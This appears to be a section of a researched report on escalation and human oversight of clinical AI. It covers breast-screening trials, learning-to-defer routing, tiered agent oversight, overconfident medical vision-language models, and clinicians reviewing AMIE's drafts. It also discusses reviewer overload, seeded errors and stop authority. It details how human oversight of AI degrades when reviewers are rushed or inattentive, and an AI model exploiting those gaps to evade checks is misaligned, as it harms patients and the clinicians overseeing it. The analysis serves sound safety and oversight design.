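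*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* includes a pooled estimate for MASAI, ScreenTrustCAD and a Korean study, but recommends against using it because the studies were designed to answer different questions. Their results suggest that AI may find more cancers when readers see its marks before they decide than when it gives a separate reading that arbitrators can reject. No trial has yet directly compared these two arrangements. MASAI and PRAIM also used different software in different populations, so their larger gains may have other causes.

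EDITH may provide a fairer comparison because it runs both a replacement arm and a triage arm alongside standard double reading at the same centres. The trial's ISRCTN registry entry, *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), describes a plan to include 660,000 women at about 30 centres and randomly assign whole clinic days to one of the three arms. In the triage arm, one person reads low-scoring mammograms and two people read high-scoring ones, with the AI's result in view. Cases with very high scores always go to arbitration, so only the arbitrators can clear them.

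The trial requires at least one additional cancer detected per 1,000 women for the benefit to count as clinically meaningful. It allows no more than two additional recalls per 1,000, a much stricter limit than the 5-point margin in the NHS arbitration study. Women whose images the AI cannot read will receive standard double reading but still count in their assigned arm, so the results will include the effect of those failures. Arbitration rates, workload and reader behaviour are secondary outcomes.

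The EDITH trial has no results yet. The government announced it in February 2025, and recruitment began in Cambridge on 23 November 2026, according to NDTV's *Can AI Detect Breast Cancer Earlier?* NHS England expects recruitment to continue for three years (*First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*). The final analysis needs a second screening round or more than three years of follow-up, so the effect on interval cancers is unlikely to be clear before late 2032.

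## Escalation: deciding which cases go to whom

In the breast screening programmes, at least one person read every mammogram, and disagreements went to an arbitrator. Much hospital work has no second reader, and specialists can see only a fraction of the patients, so a person or a rule has to determine which ones they see. This choice is especially important when an AI system handles routine cases alone, because a case it does not escalate may never reach a clinician.

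### The parts of an escalation rule

A complete rule has five parts. The examples below are invented.

| Part | Ward patient | AI system reading chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | High early-warning score, or a worried nurse | AI confidence below 90% |
| Destination | Junior doctor | Duty radiologist |
| Time limit | 30 minutes | One hour |
| What travels with the case | Vital signs, history, the nurse's concern | Image, clinical question, reason for escalation |
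| If nobody answers | The nurse calls the consultant | The case goes to another radiologist, and the AI's answer stays on hold |

The last row is easy to forget. If the software releases the AI's answer when nobody has reviewed a case within the hour, people will check fewer cases on the busiest nights.

The information sent with a case also affects the specialist's answer. Some hospitals use SBAR, a template for urgent calls that covers the situation, background, assessment and recommendation. An AI system could send similar information, but including its own diagnosis may bias the specialist towards it. The system can instead give the reason for escalation and withhold its diagnosis until the specialist has formed a view.

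Triggers fall into four main types, and each has a blind spot.

| Trigger | Example | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | A high sepsis score | Dangerous cases with a low score |
| Uncertainty | The model gives its diagnosis a 55% probability | Errors made with high confidence |
| Disagreement | Two readers differ, as in breast screening | Errors that both make |
| Novelty | The scanner is unlike any in the training data | Errors on cases that look familiar |

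When a case is uncertain, one more blood test might settle the question without a more senior person. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) gave three language models a choice between diagnosing the patient, asking for one more piece of information and handing the case to a clinician. They presented each of 50 synthetic patients with a quarter, half, three-quarters and all of the evidence revealed, which made 200 situations. At least two models chose different actions in 137 of these.

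The models were not told how much evidence remained. When they had all of it, Gemini 3.7 Flash made a diagnosis in 92% of cases, while Qwen 3.8 27B requested more evidence in half. A hospital that replaced one model with another could therefore get very different escalations under the same written rule.

Yang and Wu also compared Qwen's results with all three options to its results when it could only decide or abstain. The option to request an item prevented some wrong diagnoses but also lost some correct ones. Qwen made a diagnosis after 68% of its requests when it got the item it had chosen, and after 57% when it got a random one, but this difference could be due to chance. Choosing the item did not reliably lead to more correct diagnoses.

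### Why staff do not always escalate

Hospitals had escalation ladders, such as nurse to junior doctor to consultant, long before they had AI. Some also have a rapid response team to treat patients who suddenly get worse. A written protocol usually specifies whom to call and when.

Staff often depart from escalation protocols. O'Neill, Clyne and colleagues (2021), in *Why do healthcare professionals fail to escalate*, cite a study of serious adverse events in which staff had strictly followed the protocol in only 8% of cases. *Successfully initiating an escalation of care in acute ward settings* puts the rate of failure to escalate at 10% to 50%. The figures are compatible because a nurse can call for help without following every step on time.

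To find out why, O'Neill and colleagues combined 18 interview, focus-group and observation studies from seven countries, with 599 participants. Staff described fear, hierarchy, conflict, unclear accountability and a lack of resources. The response team's behaviour could encourage or discourage calls, as a nurse who gets a hostile reception may hesitate next time. Overconfidence and lack of confidence were both barriers, since a nurse may believe that she can manage the patient alone or doubt that the patient is ill enough to justify a call.

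An automatic message to the doctor would avoid some of these social barriers but also bypass the nurse's judgment. *Human factors in escalating acute ward care*, a synthesis of 24 qualitative studies, found that staff escalated most successfully when they could support their concern with numbers. Nurses also noticed fatigue and changes in skin colour and personality, which the scores did not capture well. Staff found it harder to get help for a patient whose score was below the threshold.

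Ede, Jeffs and colleagues (2019), in *A qualitative exploration of escalation of care in the acute ward setting*, reported similar doubts after 55 hours of observation at two English hospital sites. Nurses questioned the scores' sensitivity and specificity and described situations in which the scores failed. Some patients also reach intensive care without triggering an alert. A nurse's concern should therefore trigger escalation even when every score is normal.

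This evidence identifies barriers but can't show how often each one prevents a call. O'Neill and colleagues ended their search in February 2018, so their review reveals little about how staff respond to newer AI alerts.

### Learning to defer

The simplest way for an AI system to escalate is to hand over every case in which its confidence falls below a threshold. This method doesn't account for whether a person would do any better. For example, a radiologist may also be unable to interpret a blurred image, in which case the handover takes time without improving the decision.

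*Learning to defer* addresses this by estimating how likely each available decision-maker is to be wrong on a particular case. With several experts, the system sends the case to the option with the lowest total:

total = probability of error × harm of an error + cost of consultation

Suppose a wrong decision does 100 units of harm. An AI system has a 10% risk of error on this case, a generalist 6% and a specialist 2%. The AI costs nothing to consult, the generalist costs 3 units and the specialist 6. In the last column, the specialist costs 2 units more because the specialist's queue is full.

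| Option | Expected harm | Consultation cost | Total | Total with a full queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Generalist | 6 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| Specialist | 2 | 6 | 8 | 10 |

The specialist is the best choice when the queue is short and the generalist is best when it is full, but the choice also depends on the harm. With a short queue, all three options tie at a harm of 75. The AI is best below that and the specialist is best above it, so the generalist is never the sole best choice. When the queue is full, the extra 2 units make the generalist best for harms between 75 and 125, so in this example the generalist is useful only because the specialist is busy.

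The surcharge represents what another patient loses when one patient takes the specialist's time. Suppose a second patient has error risks of 30% with the AI, 20% with the generalist and 5% with the specialist, giving totals of 30, 23 and 11. The specialist has one free slot. Compared with the next-best option, seeing the specialist would lower the second patient's total by 12 but the first patient's by only 1. The combined total is 31 (8 + 23) if the first patient gets the slot for arriving earlier, and 20 (9 + 11) if the second patient gets it. Any surcharge between 1 and 12 would send the second patient to the specialist and the first to their next-best option.

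When experts' capacity is limited, the system must choose options for all waiting cases together, minimising the sum of their totals while keeping each expert's caseload within a limit. The calculation assumes that whoever receives a case will answer it, so a hospital also needs a time limit for answers and a fallback for cases that go unanswered.

### Estimating who is good at what

The difficult part is estimating the error risks. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) points out that the main earlier methods for deferring to several experts needed every expert's answer to every training case. Hospitals rarely have such records, because most cases go to only one or two people.

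The DeCCaF system needs only one expert's answer per case. One model estimates the AI's chance of being right. Another, trained on the whole team's past decisions, estimates each member's chance of being right. A solver then assigns a batch of cases to minimise the cost of errors within each person's workload limit. Managers can change those limits from day to day without retraining the models.

Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on financial fraud alerts with teams of nine simulated analysts, and it reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4%. Real analysts get tired and change their habits, so a simulation can easily understate how hard their errors are to predict.

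They also warn against training the AI and the router together, as some methods do. Joint training lets the AI specialise in the cases it will keep and neglect those that usually go to people. If half the team is away, as would happen in a hospital on nights and holidays, the AI must decide the cases it handles worst.

*Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) describes both this joint approach and a two-stage alternative, in which developers train the AI before the router. Finding the best router directly is usually computationally intractable, so researchers minimise a smoother substitute for the true cost. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) proves guarantees for families of these substitutes under various cost functions. Even with these guarantees, organisations still need good records of who was right on which cases.

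Most of these methods learn from past data and then stay fixed, but staff change and improve. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) presents a method that instead learns each decision-maker's strengths during use, while keeping workloads within long-run limits. Such a system has to give a new doctor some cases before it can estimate how well that doctor will do, and someone would need to supervise that trial period.

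### A test on radiologists' readings

In *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, Sun, Strong and Noble (2026) used 324 chest X-rays that up to ten radiologists had read, both with and without AI help. They describe their study as the first test of learning to defer on real medical data with human readings. Other researchers had already studied when to trust a model over a clinician, so the claim depends on defining such a test fairly narrowly.

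The standard version, which could either accept the AI's answer or defer to a radiologist, was right 92.0% of the time, no better than the AI alone. A version that could also defer to a radiologist who sees the AI's output was right 97.5% of the time and sent 38% of cases to people. Radiologists with AI help on every case were right 92.3% of the time.

That is a large gain, but the router may have learned only which option is best for each finding. It did just as well without the image or the AI's answer, when its only input was which of 14 findings, such as fluid around the lungs, was in question. A printed list of the best option for each finding might therefore work equally well.

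Sun and colleagues also had to treat the radiologists as one average expert, because different radiologists had read different images. The study therefore compared three ways of handling a finding but could not test choosing between a generalist and a specialist. The three-option version also did best on two larger datasets, but the researchers simulated the AI-assisted readings for those. No radiologist received a deferred case in real time.

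### Tiered Agentic Oversight

An escalation ladder can also have a person at the top and only AI agents below. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, built one modelled on the hierarchy of nurse, physician and specialist. The agents are general-purpose language models prompted to play medical roles.

One agent reads the case and chooses the expertise the case needs. Another places agents with that expertise in three tiers, with at most three in the first, two in the second and one in the third. Each agent returns a risk level from low to critical, a confidence score from 0 to 1, its reasoning and a yes-or-no flag for escalation. Agents in the same tier can discuss the case before they decide.

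If any agent flags a case for escalation, or the tier agrees to escalate it, the request goes to the next tier, where agents can accept or reject it. If they reject it, the case returns with feedback, and the published algorithm then stops escalating it. A final agent reads all the opinions and discussions and writes the decision. The system can also request a human clinician.

The higher tier can reject a request, so a case moves up only if both tiers agree. The second tier accepted 85% of requests and the third accepted 70%. The rates don't measure whether the rejected cases were safe. A hospital that gave consultants the same right would want to follow up the patients they declined to see.

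### Benchmark results and ablations

Kim and colleagues compared the system with ten other methods, including single prompts, majority votes and debates between agents. The table gives results with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Tiered system | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedSafetyBench | Responses to unethical medical requests | 4.85 | 4.81 |
| LLM Red-teaming | Appropriate answers to difficult medical prompts | 64.6% | 60.6% |
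| SafetyBench | Multiple-choice questions on health and safety | 92.0% | 91.3% |
| Medical Triage | Decisions that match a specified ethical principle | 62.0% | 57.1% |
| MM-SafetyBench | Resistance to harmful combinations of text and images | 90.3% | 89.2% |

The tiered system's leads on SafetyBench and MM-SafetyBench are smaller than the reported variation in its own scores. For MedSafetyBench, the paper defines the score as harmfulness, so lower is safer, but it treats the highest value as the best. The researchers may have reversed the scale without saying so, but if they did not, the tiered system did worst on that benchmark.

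Kim and colleagues ran their main *ablation*, an experiment that removes parts of a system to see what each contributes, on the same benchmark. Removing the first tier lowered the score most, and removing the third lowered it least. They conclude that the first tier is the most important filter. However, removing the first tier removed three agents, while removing the third removed only one, so the number of agents may explain part of the difference.

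Another experiment varied which models worked in each tier. Putting the strongest models in the first tier and weaker ones above them did almost as well as using the strongest models in every tier. The reverse order, which resembles a hospital with its most junior staff seeing patients first, did worse. This makes sense if the first tier wrongly closes dangerous cases, because those cases never reach the stronger models above.

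The extra agents also slow the system down. In a small test with Gemini 2.0 Flash, the tiered system took an average of 19 seconds per case, compared with under 4 seconds for a single prompt. The delay hardly matters for a letter to a patient, but it could matter during a live emergency call.

### The clinician study and the confidence finding

Six doctors worked through 20 triage scenarios. They made their own decision on each, then saw the system's reasoning and commented on it. With their feedback, the system went from 8 correct answers (40%) to 12 (60%), and no correct answer became wrong. The doctors averaged 51.8% on their own.

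The improvement from 40% to 60% comes from four scenarios. If feedback were equally likely to help or harm, four changes in the same direction would happen by chance one time in eight. The doctors agreed moderately about whether each case needed human oversight (a reliability score of 0.61, where 1 is perfect), but did not agree about whether the system had dealt with the safety risks (−0.10). The study offers some support for the system's choice of cases to escalate, and much less for its final decisions.

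Kim and colleagues found that the last agent to handle a case usually had higher confidence when the system requested human help than when it did not. Confidence above 0.9 occurred mostly in cases that the system had rated as high or critical risk. The researchers take this as a sign that the system can identify when the stakes require human judgment.

A simpler explanation is that the confidence score measures how sure the agent is of its risk rating. An agent can be very sure that crushing chest pain is dangerous and less sure about a vague stomach ache. It would then escalate the chest pain because the risk is high. This is still useful, because a rule that escalated only low-confidence cases would have kept many dangerous cases from reaching a doctor.

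The risk trigger also misses dangerous cases that an agent confidently rates as low risk, since neither the confidence nor the rating gives a reason to escalate them. To find out how often this happens, someone has to check whether unescalated cases were in fact dangerous, because comparing confidence in escalated and unescalated cases can't show it.

### When confident errors stay hidden

*Answer or Defer?* (Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026) tested eight vision-language models on cases where the correct answer was known. The test set had 1,206 brain MRI slices from 150 patients treated for glioma, a type of brain tumour, and 2,682 slices from 100 healthy volunteers. Each model classified each slice by whether it showed a tumour or other gross abnormality, and gave a confidence rating. The researchers then tried every possible confidence threshold, accepting answers above it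 and sending the rest to a clinician.

Among the glioma patients, no threshold for any model kept errors to 5% or less of the accepted answers. The researchers chose the thresholds after seeing the results, which should have made the target easier to meet. With a 10% limit, the best model's answers could be accepted for 24.4% of the slices, and no other model's answers could be accepted for more than 2.5%.

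The models were about as confident when wrong as when right. Gemma-4-12B averaged 97% confidence both when it correctly reported an abnormality and when it reported one that was not there. MedGemma-4B, a model adapted for medicine, averaged 95% confidence while missing more than half of the lesions.

A common remedy is *calibration*, which adjusts the confidence scores so that answers with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. However, calibrated scores don't necessarily show which answers are wrong. If a model is right in 90% of cases and every answer has a confidence score of 90%, it is perfectly calibrated, but the scores don't help to decide which cases to escalate. The usual adjustments also keep the cases in the same order of confidence, so the same ones would still go to a person first.

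The choice of test patients can also make a poor rule look safe. On the healthy volunteers, Qwen2.5-VL-7B met a 20% error limit without deferring any cases, because it almost always answered "no". Among the glioma patients, it found only 4% of the lesions. A hospital should therefore test an escalation rule on patients like those it will be used for, and count errors separately for people with and without the disease.

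These were fairly small open-weight models looking at single slices, and some of the abnormalities came from treatment rather than tumour. Larger models or purpose-built classifiers may rank their errors better. According to *OmniMed-Jev* (2026), evaluations of clinical language models rarely report uncertainty, even though regulators and professional bodies increasingly expect it, so buyers may struggle to find out whether other models do better.

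### Random checks of unescalated cases

Organisations cannot rely on any trigger based on an AI system's own output to find the errors it makes with confidence. Suppose a system handles 1,000 cases a week and gets 100 wrong. It escalates the 200 cases in which it is least confident, and these contain 60 of the errors. The other 40 are among the 800 cases that nobody reviews. Checking a random sample of those 800 would at least let the organisation estimate how many errors it is missing.

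If clinicians check 40 of those 800 at random, they will find about two errors on average. They will miss the other 38 or so errors, so the sample does little to protect patients that week. But it gives the hospital an estimate of the error rate among unescalated answers, roughly 5%, which it could not get from the escalated cases. With only 40 checks, the estimate is very rough, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 17%.

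Measuring rare errors takes many more checks. If clinicians examine n random cases and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n. Showing that it is below 1% therefore takes about 300 checks without an error, or seven to eight weeks at 40 a week. A new scanner or software update during that time would make the earlier checks less relevant.

A hospital can sample a larger share of cases from groups in which a missed error would do the most harm, such as patients with chest pain. Every case must still have some chance of selection, and the analysis must correct for the unequal chances. Clinicians should judge the sampled cases before they see the AI's answer, or they may repeat its mistakes.

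The random sample is also useful for learning to defer. If people see only escalated cases, the records show how they perform on hard cases and almost nothing about easy ones. A router trained on those records may underestimate the staff or misjudge which cases they handle well. Random checks allow a fairer comparison between the people and the AI.

### The cost of escalating too much

A more cautious trigger can reduce missed cases, but it can also escalate more cases than reviewers have time for. In the MRI study, keeping errors among accepted answers below 10% would have meant sending about three-quarters of the glioma slices to a clinician, even with the best model, leaving only about a quarter to the AI.

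False alarms make up a larger share of alerts when the condition is rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 ward patients are about to get seriously worse, and an alert system has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. It correctly flags 8 of them and wrongly flags 99 other patients, so about 93% of its alerts are false alarms. If these false alarms make the doctor slower to respond, the 8 correctly flagged patients wait longer too.

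Waiting times also rise faster than the number of calls. If one specialist takes an average of 10 minutes per case, calls arrive at random, and consultations vary in length, a standard queueing formula gives the average wait before the specialist starts on a case.

| Calls per hour | Share of the specialist's time in use | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 67% | 20 minutes |
| 5 | 83% | 50 minutes |
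| 5.5 | 92% | 110 minutes |

Going from 5 to 5.5 calls an hour more than doubles the wait. The extra call every two hours may seem harmless to whoever makes it, because most of the delay falls on other patients. The fixed surcharge of 2 units in the earlier example would be too high on a quiet morning and far too low when the specialist is almost fully occupied.

The rule also needs an order of priority so that dangerous cases don't wait behind routine ones. A hospital then needs to watch for unnecessary escalations and missed cases. If specialists almost never change the decision on escalated cases, the trigger is probably too cautious. If random checks keep finding serious errors among the unescalated cases, the trigger is too lax or relies on the wrong signal. Both problems can occur at once, and moving the threshold will then reduce one but worsen the other.

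## Clinicians reviewing cases that AI has handled

A clinic can have an AI system do the first part of every case and a clinician check all of them, rather than use an escalation rule to send only selected cases to a person. The AI questions the patient by text, writes up the history and drafts a diagnosis, a plan and a message to the patient. The clinician then approves, edits or rejects the draft. *Review* means that a person checks work an AI system has already done and has the power to change it. Review is *asynchronous* if the clinician does it after the conversation has ended, whenever they are free.

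A reviewer starts with less information than a clinician who sees the patient. If the AI never asked about chest pain, neither the summary nor the full transcript will mention it, and the reviewer has to notice that the question is missing.

### How guardrailed AMIE works

Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) built and tested a system for physicians to review cases that AI has handled, described in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*. They used AMIE, Google's research system for medical conversations, and added a rule (the "guardrail") against giving a patient individual medical advice. The rule covers any diagnosis based on the patient's own symptoms, history or results, and any test, treatment, referral or change of habits suggested for that patient. Only the overseeing physician can authorise such advice.

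Three AI agents share the work. The first takes a history, forms a provisional list of diagnoses, asks questions to narrow it, and reads a summary back to the patient for correction. The second checks every reply before the patient sees it and can rewrite it up to three times to remove advice. The third writes a SOAP note, a standard clinical note with four parts: what the patient reports (subjective), measurements and test results (objective), the likely diagnoses (assessment) and the next steps (plan). It also drafts the message to the patient.

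The rule is hard to apply consistently. Three medical students labelled 1,309 turns of earlier AMIE conversations and agreed on 80% of them. The underlying model matched the final labels about 96% of the time, but those labels came from the two students who agreed with each other most often.

Ten physicians helped design the overseeing physician's screen, which the researchers call the clinician cockpit. It shows the transcript, the SOAP note and the draft message side by side. The physician can edit the note and the message before either sending the message or asking for a follow-up consultation.

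### The simulated consultations

In a randomised crossover design, actors playing patients went through each of 60 scenarios three times, once with guardrailed AMIE, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. In the US, nurse practitioners and physician assistants often work under some degree of physician supervision. The two human groups had 20 members each, followed the same rule against advice as AMIE and wrote the same kind of note.

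Another 20 physicians, with a median of 12 years' experience, reviewed the cases without knowing who had taken the history. Independent physicians then rated the results.

| Measure | Guardrailed AMIE | Primary care physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept to the rule against advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| First diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
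| Invented or misremembered details | 12.5% | 21% | 14.3% |
| Reviewer sent the message, edited or not | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Overall quality after review rated favourably | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |

AMIE also asked about 64% of the warning symptoms listed for each scenario, compared with 40% and 52% for the two human groups. An AI model scored the diagnoses, but the physicians also rated AMIE highest.

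Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair to the clinicians. Doctors learn to link their questions to a diagnosis and to tell patients what they think, but in this study they had to withhold their opinions while working by text chat, with no special training. The human groups' results therefore reflect how hard the task was under these conditions and can't be used to judge how well the same people practise.

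Reviewing an AMIE case took about 40% less physician time than a complete text consultation had taken in an earlier AMIE study. This compares two separate experiments, neither of which involved spoken visits. AMIE's cases took slightly longer to review than the human groups' cases, probably because its notes were longer.

### What the review added

Across all groups, the reviewers thought about 40% of the drafts' sections needed a clinically significant edit. But their edits improved the quality of AMIE's diagnoses in only 4 of the 60 scenarios and reduced it in 13. Edits to the human groups' work helped more often, in 12 scenarios for the physicians and 10 for the other clinicians.

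Part of this may be regression towards the mean, since a strong draft has more room to get worse. The reviewers may also have been editing for purposes that the raters did not share. In interviews, seven reviewers described editing as mentally demanding, often because one note had to suit the patient, other clinicians and the billing department. Many edits only shortened AMIE's text. The reviewers also consistently removed invented details, and some of their edits added safety advice.

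The raters still judged that the reviewing physician had not edited the message appropriately in 43.3% of AMIE's cases. The favourable overall result is therefore due more to the quality of AMIE's drafts than to the physicians' corrections. The physicians had no training for this task, so training might help. A wider choice of actions might also help, because some physicians wanted to telephone the patient, order a test or call an ambulance.

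No patient in the simulation could get worse while a case waited, so the study left out the danger most specific to asynchronous review. Raters found that plans from all three groups sometimes left out escalation when it was needed. In a real service, a patient describing stroke symptoms can't wait in the same queue as one with a rash, so the software needs an emergency route that doesn't depend on the reviewer. The scenarios also had scripted symptoms and known answers. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study.

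### Evidence from working clinics

AMIE has since chatted with real patients, but under closer supervision. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients at a Boston primary care practice chatted with it up to five days before an urgent appointment. This version told patients about possible diagnoses without waiting for approval. A physician watched every chat live, could stop it, and corrected any errors with the patient afterwards.

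The supervisors stopped none of the 100 chats, but the true rate of stops could still be as high as about 3%, or nine a day in a service handling 300 cases daily. They commented to patients three times, for example to correct AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come. AMIE's list of diagnoses included the final diagnosis for 90% of the 98 patients who went on to their appointment. Evaluators who did not know whether a plan came from AMIE or a clinician rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and more cost-effective.

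These results support the safety of AMIE's conversations more than they support asynchronous review. Each chat took up one physician's time, and the patient then saw another clinician, so the arrangement added work. The study also excluded anyone with a known pregnancy or a mental health complaint.

Clinicians were meant to read AMIE's summary before the visit, but in 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, they had not had a chance to do so. Research staff sent the summaries by email, and better software would probably reduce that figure. These patients were still protected because they saw a clinician at the appointment. In an asynchronous service, the software must hold the message until somebody has read the case, or the missing check will go unnoticed.

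Vedadi and colleagues describe other services that place the review at different points. At K Health, a US virtual clinic, a chatbot takes the history and suggests diagnoses and treatments, and clinicians read the transcript and deal with the patient themselves. At Alan Health, a doctor must rate every reply from a chatbot called Mo within 15 minutes and can take over. Frequent checks allow earlier correction but make the service depend on doctors being available. Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* announces a trial with Included Health, a US provider, which could supply the missing comparison. Google still describes AMIE as a research system that needs more study before clinical deployment.

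There is more evidence on simpler drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients. In live pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts, edited nearly all of those they sent, and did not consistently save time.

Human checking reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8% in a study cited in *For the record*, a review of speech technology in healthcare. Reviewers can spot a garbled drug name fairly easily, but omissions are harder to find because nothing on the page looks wrong.

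An audit reported in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* found one invented detail in 50 AI drafts, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who worked from that draft removed the detail, but the least experienced left it in. One error is far too few to estimate how often physicians catch such mistakes, but it is a reason to consider who the reviewers will be as well as how many are needed.

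### A staffing sum

Suppose a clinic's AI system handles 300 cases a day and a clinician needs 4 minutes to review each one carefully. Reviewing them all takes 300 × 4 = 1,200 minutes, or 20 hours a day. If each clinician can spend 5 hours a day on reviews, the clinic needs four clinicians, with no time to spare. A fifth clinician would leave some room for a busy morning or an absence.

If 2% of the drafts contain a serious error, there are 6 such drafts a day. Even with twenty hours of review, reviewers who catch 70% of them miss 1.8 a day. If their attention slips and they catch only 40%, they miss 3.6.

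Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, expresses the limit as a general condition:

V × L ≤ C

V is the number of outputs that need review in a period, L is the time a proper review takes, and C is the reviewer time available. If V × L exceeds C, reviewers must skip some outputs or give each less attention. In the example, V × L and C both equal 1,200 minutes, so reviewers have no time to properly review any more cases.

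Suppose 330 cases arrive each day. Reviewers who spend 4 minutes on each case finish 300 a day, so after ten days 300 cases are waiting and patients wait an extra day. If a manager wants the backlog cleared by tomorrow evening, the reviewers have 1,200 minutes for 630 cases, or 1.9 minutes each. They can finish only by lowering the standard of review, though nobody has decided to lower it.

The next table assumes that the catch rate falls steadily from 70% at 4 minutes to 40% at 2 minutes. That relationship is invented, and the real one will vary with the cases and the reviewers.

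| Cases a day | Minutes per case | Catch rate | Serious errors | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 4 | 70% | 6 | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| 400 | 3 | 55% | 8 | 4.4 | 3.6 |
| 600 | 2 | 40% | 12 | 4.8 | 7.2 |

Doubling the caseload quadruples the missed errors but hardly changes the number caught, so a manager who counts only the errors that reviewers report would see almost no difference. Short staffing can even make the AI appear to have improved. If half the reviewers are ill and the others must clear the usual 300 cases, they have 2 minutes for each and catch 2.4 errors instead of 4.2.

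Naito's best evidence for this effect comes from patent offices. Examiners whose promotions left them fewer hours for each application searched less, granted more patents, and granted patents that were less valid on average. Medical reviewers may respond differently, and Naito calls his condition an uncalibrated hypothesis.

He also excludes diagnosis by a fixed medical staff, reasoning that the institution controls its own caseload. That is reasonable for X-rays ordered by the hospital's doctors, but less convincing for a chatbot that patients can open at any hour. If demand for such a chatbot grew by 30% a year, the fifth reviewer in the example would be fully occupied after about ten months.

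### Controls on reviewer load

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, August 2026), a report for the Australian government, sets out ways to keep AI systems from producing work faster than people can check it. The report covers organisations in general, and the table applies five of its proposals to the 300-case clinic.

| Control | How the clinic might use it | Closest evidence |
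|---|---|---|
| Load limits by risk tier | At most 15 routine or 8 high-risk cases per reviewer per hour | The patent offices, which suggest that time per case matters |
| Seeded errors | Insert drafts with known mistakes and count how many reviewers catch | None in the sources cited here |
| Tracking time and overrides | Record minutes per case and the share of drafts changed | Vedadi and colleagues measured both, but not as a safeguard |
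| Authority to stop or reverse | A reviewer can halt a chat, recall a message or cancel an order | Supervisors in the Boston clinic could stop chats but never did |
| Slowing the AI | Pause new routine conversations when the queue passes a limit | Naito's simulation, outside medicine |

Reid and colleagues give no test results for these controls. The closest clinical test of any of them is probably the MASAI trial, which kept a second reader only for the highest-scoring mammograms. The trial supports giving riskier cases more review, but it did not test a cap on each reader's workload.

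A high-risk tier also takes time from other cases. If 60 of the 300 cases are high-risk and get 7.5 minutes each, the remaining 240 get about 3 minutes each unless the clinic adds hours. The routine limit of 15 cases an hour, or 4 minutes each, rules out that pace, so the reviewers would not finish. The clinic would then have to add staff, let patients wait or slow the intake.

Reviewing times and override rates are easy to collect but ambiguous. If a reviewer approves 98% of drafts, the drafts may be excellent or the reviewer may have stopped reading them. A reviewer who changes half may be catching mistakes or, like some of AMIE's reviewers, making edits that don't help.

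The clinic can distinguish between these explanations by seeding errors, because it knows the right answers in advance. If reviewers catch 14 of 20 seeded errors, the estimated catch rate is 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 48% and 85%. Seeding four errors a day for 20 working days gives 80, which at the same catch rate narrows the range to about 59% to 79% and takes a little over five reviewer-hours a month.

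The seeded errors must also resemble the AI's real mistakes. A test that used only wrong doses would not show whether reviewers notice missing questions. Adding four seeded errors to six real ones raises the share of faulty drafts from 2% to 3.3%. This may keep reviewers more alert, since people tend to check less when errors are rare. The software must block a seeded draft from reaching a patient if a reviewer approves it.

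The authority to stop the AI matters most when reviewers find a repeated fault, because rejecting one draft protects only one patient. If the system has begun to mishandle a common drug, the reviewer needs to be able to pause it and recall messages that colleagues have already approved. These steps protect a patient less once they have acted on the advice, because many treatments can't be reversed.

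Slowing the AI protects clinicians' time for review, but it makes patients wait longer. In Naito's simulation, a design that capped the work admitted for review delayed overload by a median of three years compared with adding reviewer capacity alone. He assumed the ranges for his parameters, and his examples were patents, court filings and academic papers. A clinic could not make a person with a worsening infection wait like a patent applicant, so it would need another service to send them to.

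### Whether a person should check every output

Supporters of universal review can point to the law and to professional practice. Diagnosing and treating individual patients is a regulated activity, and guardrailed AMIE is designed around the view that a licensed professional must authorise it. Supporters can also argue that a reviewer who reads every case has a chance to catch the confident errors that escalation rules can miss.

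Some hospital leaders doubt that clinician review of AI-handled cases works. Becker's Hospital Review's *As AI identifies more at-risk patients, health systems face a capacity challenge* reports a conference discussion in which Sri Adusumalli, chief health information officer of Penn Medicine, said that "we humans are terrible at vigilance of algorithms" and that there are too few people anyway. Michael Pfeffer of Stanford Health Care said that a human in the loop is neither feasible nor necessary in every instance, because doctors will not check every summary and citation. He considered people critical where someone has to act, such as when a patient needs fluids.

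Research on software gives some support to the point about vigilance. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They felt confident but missed defects that caused no visible failure, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of specific faults. This suggests that a reviewer with a short list of questions, such as which dangerous diagnosis the AI has not ruled out, may do better than one who is asked whether the draft looks right, though clinics would have to test this.

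The AMIE reviewers read the drafts and changed a good deal, so inattention can't fully explain why quality did not improve. Keeping them more alert might only have led to more edits. They may have needed an agreed standard for what a good message contains, or a way to ask the patient another question.

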